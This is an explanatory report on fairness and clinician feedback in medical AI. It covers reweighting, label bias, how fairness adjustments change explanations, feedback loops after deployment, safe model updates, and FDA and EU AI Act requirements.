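A retrained model can be more accurate on average and still serve some groups of patients worse than others. Clinicians seldom help correct this. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found 467 studies on the subject up to September 2024, only 33 of which involved clinicians. In 16 of these, clinicians assessed a model's outputs. Another 12 were experiments on how clinicians make decisions with AI, including the Michigan trial with its deliberately biased models. In the remaining five, clinicians gave feedback that refined the system.

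Researchers have mostly treated fairness as a calculation. In 435 of the 467 studies, they used measures that compare groups, such as the difference in accuracy between men and women. In 200 studies, they looked for bias without trying to reduce it. They used explanations in 41 studies, usually to find out where a bias came from, for example by checking whether race or sex contributed strongly to the predictions. A clinician could do that check by reading a SHAP chart, but it only catches bias when the model uses race or sex directly, and other inputs can carry the same information.

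### Feedback on videos of surgeons

Liu and colleagues cite two papers from one project as examples of feedback that refined a system. The project's model, SAIS, classifies a surgeon's needle handling or needle driving in short clips of robotic prostate surgery as low or high skill. The people at risk of unfair treatment are the surgeons. Hospitals might one day use such ratings to decide who may operate. *Human visual explanations mitigate bias in AI-based assessment of surgeon skills* (Kiyasseh, Laca and colleagues, 2023) tested whether SAIS rates some groups of surgeons less accurately than others. The same group examined the model's explanations in *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* (2023).

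Two trained raters, from a team of medical students and surgical residents, provided the feedback. They watched clips already classified as low skill and marked the seconds that showed why, such as when the surgeon had to grasp the needle again. They practised until their marked segments overlapped by 80%. When they still disagreed, the researchers kept only the seconds that both had marked. The raters supplied the right explanations themselves rather than reviewing the model's, and the researchers retrained SAIS with an extra loss for failing to predict which frames the raters had marked.

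Kiyasseh and colleagues measured how often a low-skill rating was correct for the group of surgeons where it was correct least often. For needle driving at the hospital that supplied the training videos, the extra loss improved that group's figure by 19% when surgeons were grouped by the size of the patient's prostate. When they were grouped by experience, it improved by 20% or 32%, as the paper gives different figures in different passages. The gains were smaller elsewhere. The 19% improvement fell to 1% at a German hospital, and some groups at a hospital in Houston did worse than before.

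The direction of the bias also differed between hospitals, so checking only one could mislead a team about whom the model disadvantaged at another. Before the extra training, the model's low-skill ratings for needle driving at the first hospital were correct 85% of the time for novices and 75% for experts. In Houston, they were correct 57% of the time for novices and 80% for experts, though the Houston videos came from only five surgeons.

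The model's explanations improved more for needle handling, but its ratings improved more for needle driving. For needle handling, the match between the model's important frames and the raters' rose from 0.49 to 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the AUC rose only from 0.849 to 0.859. For needle driving, the match hardly changed, but the AUC rose from 0.822 to 0.850. Developers who want fairer ratings therefore have to measure the ratings themselves for each group.

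### Reweighting groups of patients

Most developers who adjust a model for fairness have no such marks. They often use reweighting, which can balance groups of patients just as it balances X-rays with and without a marker.

Suppose the training records cover 60 men, of whom 36 are ill, and 40 women, of whom 10 are ill. Illness is more common among the men (60%) than among the women (25%), so a model can use sex, or anything that goes along with sex, to predict it. To remove that link, the developer gives every patient the weight

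$$w=\frac{P(\text{group})\,P(\text{outcome})}{P(\text{group, outcome})}$$

The weight for each combination of sex and illness is the share of patients who would fall into it if sex and illness were unrelated, divided by the share who actually do. Women make up 40% of the patients and 46% of all patients are ill, so if the two were unrelated, we would expect 18.4% of patients to be ill women. Only 10% are, so each ill woman gets a weight of 18.4 / 10, or 1.84.

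| | Patients | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill men | 36 | 0.77 | 27.6 |
| Healthy men | 24 | 1.35 | 32.4 |
| Ill women | 10 | 1.84 | 18.4 |
| Healthy women | 30 | 0.72 | 21.6 |

In the weighted data, 46% of both men and women are ill, so a patient's sex alone doesn't help a model predict illness. The model may still flag more men than women, because the weights don't change patients' symptoms or blood results.

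### Disease or missed diagnosis

Reweighting is meant to remove the difference between 60% and 25%. Whether it should be removed depends on what caused it, and the same records are consistent with two very different explanations.

If the disease really is less common in women, a model that learned only the weighted averages would overstate women's risk by 21 percentage points and understate men's by 14. Some healthy women might have unnecessary tests, and some ill men might miss treatment.

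Women may instead be ill as often as men, with doctors overlooking many of them. In that case 24 of the 40 women are ill, but 14 of them are recorded as healthy. Reweighting moves the model's average risk for women in the right direction, but the 14 are still labelled healthy. If doctors overlooked them because their symptoms were unusual, the model will learn that those symptoms are harmless. Correcting the 14 labels would help these women more than reweighting, which mainly gives more influence to the ten whom doctors had already diagnosed.

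We cannot tell these two situations apart by any calculation on the 100 records, but clinicians may know facts that distinguish them, such as whether women with chest pain get the same tests as men, or whether a laboratory uses one cut-off for both sexes. Liu and colleagues describe such a problem in MELD, a score that helps decide who receives a liver transplant. MELD relies on creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, and applies the same reference standard to men and women. Women usually have less creatinine, so the score underestimates their kidney problems and lowers their chance of a transplant. A liver specialist could suggest a different marker, such as cystatin C, which Liu and colleagues recommend as less biased.

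Clinicians and developers can also be too quick to assume that a difference between groups reflects disease. *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Anderson and Visweswaran, 2025) describes UTICalc, a calculator for the risk of a urinary tract infection in young children with a fever. Its developers included race as an input because it was associated with infection. A later analysis found that this had built racial bias into the calculator and perpetuated existing disparities in treatment.

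When a clinician suspects missed diagnoses, the hospital could therefore check by testing a random sample of the women recorded as healthy. If several turn out to be ill, the developers can estimate how many labels are wrong and see which kinds of patients are affected. The hospital can also act before the developers fix the model. Liu and colleagues suggest giving patients who are prone to underdiagnosis an extra test or an earlier appointment with a clinician.

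### Ten clinicians and a reweighted heart model

*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* uses both clinicians' ratings and group reweighting, so it looks like an example of feedback leading to a fairer model. Ten cardiologists and internists, with 3 to 15 years of experience, each had a 30-minute session in which they saw three anonymised cases with four kinds of explanation. They rated the explanations from 1 (not useful) to 5 (very useful).

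| Explanation | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart for the whole model | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual statement | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| LIME explanation of one case | 3.1 | 0.8 |

The fourth kind, a SHAP chart for a single patient, has no published rating, although it is the SHAP display a clinician would need when treating someone. The clinicians were fairly consistent about which displays they found useful (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71). But a display's usefulness has little to do with whether the model treats men and women fairly, and the team did not use the ratings or comments in the reweighting.

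The team reweighted the data from 303 patients in Cleveland used to train a heart-disease model. They weighted each patient by 1/*P*(sex | outcome), then scaled the weights to add up to the number of patients. In the example above, ill patients would again make up 46% of each sex's total weight, but the 40 women would also have as much total weight as the 60 men.

The demographic parity difference, which is the gap between men and women in the share whom the model predicts to be ill, fell from 0.31 to 0.04. The equalized odds gap rose from 0.00 to 0.03. It is the larger of the gaps between men and women in the true positive rate (the share of ill patients whom the model detects) and the false positive rate (the share of healthy patients whom it wrongly flags).

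According to these figures, the original model made errors at the same rate for both sexes. The share of a group whom a model flags depends on its error rates and on *p*, the share of the group who are ill:

$$\text{share flagged}=\text{TPR}\times p+\text{FPR}\times(1-p)$$

If the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same for both sexes, subtracting the women's share from the men's leaves

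$$\text{parity difference}=(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,(p_{\text{men}}-p_{\text{women}})$$

In the earlier example, a model that detects 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones, of either sex, would flag 58% of the men and 30% of the women. The 28-point gap comes entirely from the different rates of recorded illness. Likewise, the 0.31 in the heart study shows that a larger share of the men had a diagnosis of heart disease. Ten heart and internal medicine doctors could have discussed whether the men had more heart disease or the women's had been missed, but none of their published comments mentions this.

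The same formula gives reason to doubt the figures after reweighting. TPR minus FPR cannot exceed 1, so an original parity difference of 0.31 means that recorded illness was at least 31 percentage points more common among the men. For the same patients, a model can reach a parity difference of 0.04 and an equalized odds gap of 0.03 only if its TPR exceeds its FPR by less than 0.25. Guessing gives equal TPR and FPR, while a model with 86% accuracy on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients would have a TPR about 0.7 above its FPR.

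One possible explanation is that the "before" figures describe the recorded diagnoses, not a model's predictions. The team says it ran the first audit before training, when it may have had only those diagnoses to compare. Comparing the diagnoses with themselves would show no errors, so the equalized odds gap would be exactly zero, and the parity difference would be the difference in recorded illness between groups.

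Other figures in the study also conflict. The accuracy after reweighting is 88% in one table and 86% in another. The parity difference in production is at most 0.05 in the abstract but 0.07 in the results section, which is above the limit at which the team's software should block a model. The test set was also only a fifth of the 303 patients, or about 61 people. Even if ten of them were ill women, a changed prediction for one of those women would shift the women's true positive rate by 0.10, so the rise from 0.00 to 0.03 could easily be chance.

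The team also ran its audit on a dataset of 70,000 patients. The parity differences there were already about 0.02 or less, so no model needed reweighting, and this audit didn't test how well reweighting works. There is only weak support for the team's claim that reweighting preserved the model's clinical usefulness, because neither version was much better than treating everyone. At a risk threshold of 15%, the net benefit was 0.412 with either version and 0.411 if doctors treated everyone.

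Clinicians could have helped earlier by choosing which measure to equalise across groups. Anderson and Visweswaran argue that giving each group the same share of positive predictions is rarely the right goal in medicine, because a disease is often more common in one group than another. For a screening test, they would compare the share of ill people the model finds in each group. Liu and colleagues mention liver transplantation as a field where equal rates of positive decisions matter more, because the aim is fair access to a scarce treatment. When illness rates differ, a model that is better than guessing cannot equalise both the share of positive predictions and the error rates, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness patients need.

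### When the label measures the wrong thing

Equal error rates are only meaningful if the label is right. In a well-known example, US health systems used an algorithm to identify patients with complex needs for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) traced the algorithm's bias against Black patients to its label. The developers had used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Less money was spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the algorithm ranked Black patients as healthier and fewer of them got the extra care.

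The algorithm would be unfair even if every spending record were accurate. Reweighting does not solve this, because it only changes how much each patient counts in training. A very ill woman whose care cost little is still labeled as needing no help, however heavily her record is weighted. An audit that used spending as the true outcome would not reveal the problem either, because the algorithm could identify high-cost patients equally well in every group and pass with an equalized odds gap of zero.

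A SHAP chart would probably have looked sensible too, with earlier spending, age and chronic illnesses near the top. To find the fault, a clinician has to question what the model predicts, not just how it predicts it. The template for Mr A has one row per feature, so it doesn't prompt clinicians to do that. Developers could add a row for the outcome and ask whether two patients who are equally ill would always get the same label. A nurse who has seen patients miss appointments because they couldn't afford them might well say no. To fix the fault, developers need to train the model on a more direct measure of health, such as the number of active chronic illnesses, and then check for gaps again.

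### Choosing inputs and models

Clinicians' knowledge can also shape which information a model uses. Liu and colleagues found ten papers in which developers tried to improve fairness by refining the choice of features, for instance by adding social determinants of health such as income or housing. They cite *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools* (George and colleagues, 2023), which concerns patients with cancer. Social information can make a model more or less fair. An oncologist may know that patients who live alone arrive at hospital later and sicker, and a model with that information could flag them sooner. But if the model is trained to predict spending or hospital use as a stand-in for need, it may underestimate how much care poorer patients need because they get less.

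FAIM (fairness-aware interpretable modeling), published in 2024, gives clinicians a different role, which is to choose among several models that are about equally accurate. There is often such a choice, as there was with the two prostate-cancer models. In an invented example, three models for admitting emergency patients all have an AUC of 0.80. Among patients who need a bed, the first model's detection rate is 12 percentage points lower for women than for men. The second has a gap of 3 points but lowers its risk estimate for patients who need an interpreter. The third has a gap of 4 points and uses only vital signs and blood results. A program that minimised the gap would pick the second model, but a doctor who read the models' explanations would probably prefer the third.

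With this method, clinicians compare models, which is easier than designing a correction, and the chosen model keeps its accuracy. But they can only choose from the models they are given. If all of these learned from the same biased label, even the one that looks fairest will have the same fault.

### An adjusted model needs a new review

A model's reasons may change after clinicians have approved them if developers then adjust the model for fairness. Anderson and Visweswaran tested this on three datasets, which covered urinary infections in children, bleeding in patients on blood thinners, and reoffending by criminal defendants. They trained four types of model on each dataset, then retrained them with a limit on the equalized odds gap between Black people and everyone else. They ranked the features by average SHAP value before and after retraining, and calculated Spearman's correlation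 between the two rankings, which is 1 if the rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Model of urinary infection | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Random forest | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Neural network | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

These models had seven features, so a correlation of 0.96 means that two neighbours in the ranking swapped places. A correlation of 0.61 means a much larger change, such as the most important feature dropping to fifth place, the next four each moving up one, and the last two swapping. The neural network's ranking also changed more for Black children than for the others, and a clinician who reviewed only a few cases from one group could miss this.

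A review should cover a model's predictions as well as the reasons for them, because a model can pass a fairness test even though any paediatrician would reject it. The neural network detected 53% of the infections before the adjustment and 1.5% afterwards. It passes a test of equalized odds because a model that classifies almost nobody as ill makes nearly the same errors in every group.

The study marks two rankings as "differ significantly" when a test failed to show that they were related. With only seven features, that is weak evidence of a difference, and one of the marked pairs has a correlation of 0.93. The researchers also used only one method of adjustment, and no clinicians judged whether the new rankings made less sense.

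Anderson and Visweswaran found much more stable rankings for the bleeding models, with overall correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 and hardly any loss of accuracy. These results may be misleading, because the published precision, recall and accuracy of the logistic regression imply that about half the test patients had a major bleed, compared with 2.3% of the original patients. The researchers must therefore have rebalanced the data. If they did this by copying the patients who had bleeds before setting some aside for testing, the same people would appear in both the training and test sets. That could explain why the other three models were 98% or 99% accurate.

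Lucas, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An ExplainableFair Framework for Prediction of Substance Use Disorder Treatment Completion*, make the change in explanations part of the procedure. They first trained a logistic regression on 10,673 stays and outpatient treatments at a US addiction-treatment provider, to predict which patients would leave before completing treatment. They then continued training it with a penalty on the differences between groups:

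$$L=(\text{TPR}_0-\text{TPR}_1)^2+(\text{FPR}_0-\text{FPR}_1)^2$$

The subscripts stand for the two groups, such as white patients and everyone else. Finally, they compared the two models' SHAP rankings and listed the features whose ranks had changed the most.

The gap between racial groups, measured here as the average of the two differences instead of the larger one, fell from 0.073 to 0.030. The AUC hardly changed, from 0.861 to 0.859. But specificity fell from 81% to 75%, so the fairer model wrongly flags about 52 more of every 1,000 patients who would have completed treatment. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to them. A flag does little harm if it leads to an extra conversation with a counsellor, but if it leads a clinic to give the patient's place to someone else, the adjustment could harm many of the people it was supposed to help. Clinicians at the provider would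 know which is more likely.

A second review can start with the features whose rank or direction changed, so clinicians need not repeat the whole session. They could fill in the template for those features, using patients from every group, and look again at some patients whose predictions changed. A change in the ranking may be an improvement, for instance if the model now relies less on a proxy for race, but it may also have little effect on the predictions.

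Developers should ask clinicians about labels and missed diagnoses before adjusting the model, because the answers determine whether they should adjust it at all. Clinicians should review the explanations after any adjustment, because their approval is useful only if it applies to the final version.

### Biases that reviewers share

All of this relies on clinicians to recognise unfairness, but the unfair patterns in medical records often come from clinicians' own decisions. Liu and colleagues give the example of a belief that Black people tolerate more pain, which leads clinicians to systematically undertreat their pain. A model trained on past prescriptions might then recommend less pain relief for Black patients, and reviewers who hold the same belief would find its reasons plausible. If all the reviewers held it, they would agree perfectly, so high agreement between reviewers is not evidence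 that a model is fair.

Feedback could make such a model worse. Suppose developers train a model on patients' reports of pain, and it correctly predicts severe pain in a group whom doctors tend to undertreat. Reviewers might object that the prediction is too high, and an explanation loss or a direction constraint would then introduce their mistaken belief into the model.

Developers can recruit reviewers who differ in sex, ethnic background, profession and hospital, and perhaps include some patients. This makes it more likely that someone will question a shared belief, but people with different backgrounds may still have learned the same thing from the same textbooks.

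Outcome data provide a check that does not depend on who is on the panel, as long as the outcome does not come from the decisions in question. Prescriptions, diagnoses and spending all come from those decisions. A blood test that every patient receives, or a pain score that patients fill in themselves, is more independent. Deaths are harder to dispute but can still mislead, as the case of pneumonia patients with asthma showed.

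Developers can also measure the reviewers' bias directly. They could randomly assign half of the panel to review Mr A's form and the other half to review the same form for a Ms A, with identical test results and explanation. If reviewers call the prediction exaggerated more often for Ms A, and cannot give a medical reason for the difference, the developers should be careful about acting on their objections.

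In the surgical project, the people who rated the clips did not know how many operations each surgeon had performed, so they could not lower a rating because a surgeon was inexperienced. Hiding a patient's sex is harder, because a doctor needs it to interpret a creatinine or haemoglobin result. Reviewers could instead judge each explanation without the patient's sex or race, then see those details and judge it again. They would have to give a written reason for any answer they changed, which the rest of the panel could compare with the evidence.

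## Feedback and updating after a model is in use

Before release, developers can choose the reviewers, pick the cases and hide details such as a patient's sex. Once a hospital is using the model, most feedback comes from ordinary work, when a doctor dismisses an alert, corrects a diagnosis or types a complaint between patients. Unlike most review sessions, this feedback concerns real decisions. But the doctors who give it have already seen the model's output, and some have acted on it.

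### Changing one output or the whole model

Suppose a model estimates that a man with heart failure has a 20% risk of getting worse, but his doctor thinks he looks much sicker than that and admits him. The override protects this patient, but the model has not changed, so it will still estimate 20% for the next patient with the same results. The override can change the model only if the software records it and a developer later retrains the model on that record.

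Some changes affect many patients without any retraining. If a hospital lowers the threshold for an alert from a predicted risk of 50% to 40%, everyone with a risk in between starts to trigger one, although the model's weights haven't changed. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* warns that such adjustments can move a system away from the performance its developers validated. It recommends fixed limits, automatic monitoring and a log of every intervention. A hospital would be wise to test a new threshold as it would a new version of the model.

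### What the 2026 review counted

The review's team classed ten of its 15 studies as override systems, which leave the model unchanged, and five as systems that retrain on people's feedback.

| Task of the retrained system | Data or setting | What people contributed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting outcomes from protein networks in kidney cancer | Synthetic data and a protein dataset | Changes to a patient's network | Sensitivity 0.75, specificity 0.74 |
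| Predicting survival and kidney injury in COVID-19 | Stony Brook hospital | Clinicians' feedback on the model | Accuracy 92% and 88% |
| Detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays | Datasets from several centres | Examiners' input, guided by SHAP | Accuracy 92.1% or 93.3%, depending on the training method |
| Detecting an abnormal heart rhythm in children | ECGs from Texas Children's Hospital | Physicians' corrections, with LIME explanations | AUC 0.95 |
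| Recommending diets | A recommendation system for the public | Feedback on the suggestions | Success rate 80% for nutrition, 92% for sustainability |

To count among the five, a study had to involve an expert who modified the model's variables, but the model did not have to be in live use. Many of the listed "deployment settings" are datasets, and the review describes the COVID-19 feedback as part of model development. The list therefore doesn't show that feedback improved a running model at five hospitals. The count of five is also uncertain, because one of the ten override studies, on heart disease, is labeled "clinician-guided retraining".

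The results don't isolate the effect of the feedback either. For example, the review gives an AUC of 0.95 for the children's heart rhythm model, but no figure for the same model before the physicians' corrections. It also gives no response rates, so a reader cannot tell whether a model learned from a whole department or from one doctor. It mentions a sepsis warning system whose alerts clinicians could disregard, but reports no later change to that model.

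In several of these studies, clinicians saw an explanation before they gave feedback, which may have influenced their corrections. The review does not separate comments on the explanation from corrections of the output, so it cannot show how many hospital systems collect comments on explanations, or whether those comments have improved a model in use.

Olawade, Plabon and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in their narrative review, *Human in the loop artificial intelligence in healthcare*. They conclude that clinicians and AI working together make fewer errors than either alone. But they did not pool results, and a doctor who catches a model's mistakes improves the decision at hand whether or not anyone updates the model.

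### Who answers, and about which patients

Busy clinicians comment on some outputs and ignore the rest. Suppose a model sends 1,000 alerts, of which 600 are correct and 400 are false alarms. Clinicians rarely bother to confirm a correct alert, so they comment on 5% of the correct ones and 40% of the false alarms. The log then holds 30 confirmations and 160 complaints. A developer who assumes these comments are representative of all alerts will believe that 84% of alerts are false, when the true figure is 40%.

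The opposite bias is also possible. If doctors close false alarms without commenting and comment only when an alert has helped them, the log will make the model look better than it is. Developers can't tell which of these happened from the overall response rate, which is 19% in this example.

Feedback may not include patients the model missed, because there was no alert to comment on. Doctors are also more likely to open an explanation when the output is surprising, so a shortcut that produces sensible-looking outputs can go unreported for years.

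A small random sample is often more useful than a large log. If a hospital picks 100 alerts at random and pays clinicians to judge every one, the estimated share of false alarms will usually be within about ten percentage points of the true share. The hospital should also sample patients who triggered no alert.

### How a model changes its own training data

Even if every clinician gave feedback, the model would still influence the records. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In a model feedback loop, the training or validation data depend on decisions people made using earlier predictions. In an outcome feedback loop, those decisions also change the patient's outcome, which then becomes training data.

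Outcome loops can undo a model's success. In an invented example, 1,000 similar patients with heart failure each have a 40% risk of getting worse. The first model learns this risk correctly from old records. The hospital treats anyone with a predicted risk above 30%, and the treatment halves the risk. Each later model learns only from patients treated under the previous model.

| Model in use | Predicted risk | Treatment | Patients who get worse |
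|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | Yes | 200 |
| Second | 20% | No | 400 |
| Third | 40% | Yes | 200 |

The second model fits its training data, since 20% of those patients did get worse. But it is wrong about how many patients would get worse without treatment, which is what the hospital needs to know. The same problem occurred in the asthma example, except that here the first model's alerts led to the treatment that hid the risk.

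In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) analyse mathematically what happens when developers refit a score without allowing for the interventions that the old score caused. They call this "naive updating" and show that a model's actual performance can get worse even as the methods for fitting it improve.

Automatic monitoring may make the mistake more likely. *Safe AI for health and beyond* (2023) describes a prototype that tracks performance as the data change and signals when to retrain. In the heart-failure example, a simple monitor would compare the prediction of 40% with the outcome of 20%, flag the first model as out of date, and signal for retraining, which would produce the harmful second model. Before retraining, developers need to find out whether the patients or the treatment changed.

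A model can also influence labels without changing anyone's health. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a model flags 80 of the ill patients and 90 healthy ones. Doctors who have seen the flags diagnose all 80 flagged patients who are ill and wrongly diagnose 30 of the flagged patients who are healthy. They also diagnose 10 of the 20 ill patients the model missed, so the records list 120 people as ill.

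| | Compared with the truth | Compared with the records |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients whom the model flagged | 80 of 100 (80%) | 110 of 120 (92%) |
| Flagged patients who are ill | 80 of 170 (47%) | 110 of 170 (65%) |

The model looks much better than it is because some of its mistakes have been recorded as correct diagnoses. If developers retrain on these records, the next model will learn that the 30 healthy people were ill and that ten ill people were healthy. Collecting more records in the same way does not help, since they will contain the same kinds of error. Persuasive explanations like those in the chest X-ray experiment could make the problem worse by leading doctors to accept more than 30 of the 90 false alarms.

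When doctors follow a model's advice, the label needed to evaluate it can go unrecorded. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates models that predict whether a laboratory test result will be abnormal. When a prediction has high confidence, an alert suggests that the doctor not order the test. If doctors always follow the advice, only the tests with less confident predictions have results, and a developer who calculates the AUC from those alone will probably underestimate the model's performance.

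Doctors don't always follow the advice, so some results that would otherwise be missing are still recorded. Giving these results extra weight, based on how often doctors accept alerts, may not correct the figures, because doctors probably ignore alerts for particular patients, perhaps those who look unwell in a way that the record doesn't capture. The study instead selects cases using only the model's output and a random number generator. For example, a hospital could withhold the alert for a random tenth of these tests and count each of those results ten times.

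Withholding this alert does little harm because the patient still has the usual blood test, but a patient could die if a sepsis warning were withheld. When withholding alerts is that dangerous, developers may have to rely on data from before the model was in use, data from hospitals that don't use it, or a careful record of who received treatment because of an alert.

George Adam and colleagues warned in *Hidden risks of machine learning applied to healthcare* (2020) that feedback loops between a model and its future data can degrade the model. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes software for running models inside a hospital's record system, cites this paper and a later one, *Error amplification when updating deployed machine learning models* (2022).

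### A safe update, step by step

A clinician's correction should therefore pass several checks before it changes a model. The testing and release steps below draw on FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the US device regulator's guidance on changes to AI in medical devices. This report adds the repeated review of explanations. Suppose a clinician has complained, as in Mr A's case, that low sodium lowers the predicted risk.

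1. The software logs the complaint with the clinician's name, the reason, the model version and the explanation on the screen. It also records whether an alert had already led to treatment.
2. Two other clinicians judge the case without seeing the complaint or the model's output, and an engineer checks whether the sodium value is correct. If the clinicians disagree, they discuss the case, and the team keeps their original answers.
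3. Developers retrain a candidate model while the hospital continues to use the old one. They list every correction that went into the candidate, so that they can take one out if it proves wrong.
4. They test the candidate on patients whose data played no part in its development, both overall and by subgroup. A fairness limit set in advance can block the release here.
5. Clinicians review the candidate's explanations, starting with the features whose rank or direction has changed. The session can include a copy with a planted fault.
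6. If the candidate meets all the criteria, the hospital releases it, tells its users what has changed and keeps the old version ready. If not, the developers record the failure and the old model stays in use.

FDA recommends comparing a proposed update with both the original model and the latest version. Comparing it only with the latest version would let small losses add up. Suppose an acceptance rule allows sensitivity to fall by up to two percentage points, and three updates in a row each lose 1.5. Each update passes when compared with the version before it, but the third detects 85.5% of cases, while the original detected 90%.

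The guidance also includes a question about how manufacturers who reuse test data will keep developers from learning too much about it. Another question is whether errors in the reference standard (the answers that count as correct) tend to coincide with the device's errors. These errors coincided in the example with 120 recorded diagnoses, so testing against the records would have hidden the fault.

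An updated model can perform as well on average as the old one but make different mistakes. If both models have an AUC of 0.80, each correctly ranks 80 of every 100 pairs of patients in which one got worse and the other didn't, but not necessarily the same 80. The new model could reverse up to 20 pairs that the old one had right, and doctors who had learned when to trust the old model might misjudge when to trust the new one. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötleş, Denton and Wiens, 2023) proposes that, when choosing an update, developers measure how many of the old model's correct rankings the new model keeps.

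For the fifth step, developers can use a procedure from *A Scalable Workflow to Build Machine Learning Classifiers with Clinician-in-the-Loop* (2022). Three clinicians first agreed on the correct diagnosis for each patient. Clinicians then repeatedly checked the features with the largest SHAP values so that developers could remove any that were irrelevant to the disease. They did this during the classifier's development, but a team could repeat it for every candidate.

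After a model is rolled back to an earlier version, patient records still contain the diagnoses and treatments that the faulty version influenced. The log should show which version each clinician saw, so that developers can leave affected patients out of the next training set or treat their labels with caution.

### What the US and EU rules ask for

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new marketing submission before it makes a significant change to an authorised device. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review certain changes in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. If the manufacturer then follows the plan, it can release those changes without another submission.

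The December 2024 edition recommends that manufacturers keep test data away from the developers, set the acceptance criteria in advance, and not release a change that fails them. It also recommends that manufacturers state whether they will monitor performance in patient subgroups and whether they have a plan for returning to an earlier version. If clinicians supply the reference standard, it recommends reporting how many took part, their qualifications, what information they saw, and how the manufacturer resolved their disagreements.

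FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) has since replaced that edition. The National Law Review gives the date as 18 August 2025. FDA's summary of the new guidance describes the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, and "should" in it means a recommendation, but the underlying laws on marketing submissions are binding.

The plan works best for changes the manufacturer can foresee. A manufacturer could plan to retrain on data from new patients to reduce false alarms, and might include an explanation loss, since the 2024 edition includes questions about changes to loss functions. But FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. If a doctor discovers after release that a drug dose reveals the outcome to the model, the plan may not cover removing that input. The manufacturer would then need a new submission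 if the removal could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

Clinicians' labels can cause a similar problem. In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard, so it needs a new submission. A company that changes how its clinicians settle disagreements about labels should therefore check whether it is still following its plan.

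The EU's AI Act classes many medical AI systems as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them in use. These overseers must be able to interpret an output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available, and to disregard or override it. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires its developers to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence future inputs.

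This clearly covers a model that updates itself every night, but it is less clear whether it covers one that developers retrain once a year on hospital records. The loop in the heart-failure example would be just as harmful at that pace. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review.

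Neither the FDA's recommended testing steps nor these two articles of the AI Act require clinicians to review a model's explanations before an update. A manufacturer could satisfy the US recommendations with good results on untouched data, and a hospital could give its doctors the power to override a model without asking what they think of its explanations. Olawade and colleagues list compliance rules for systems that evolve through human feedback among the questions that need more attention.
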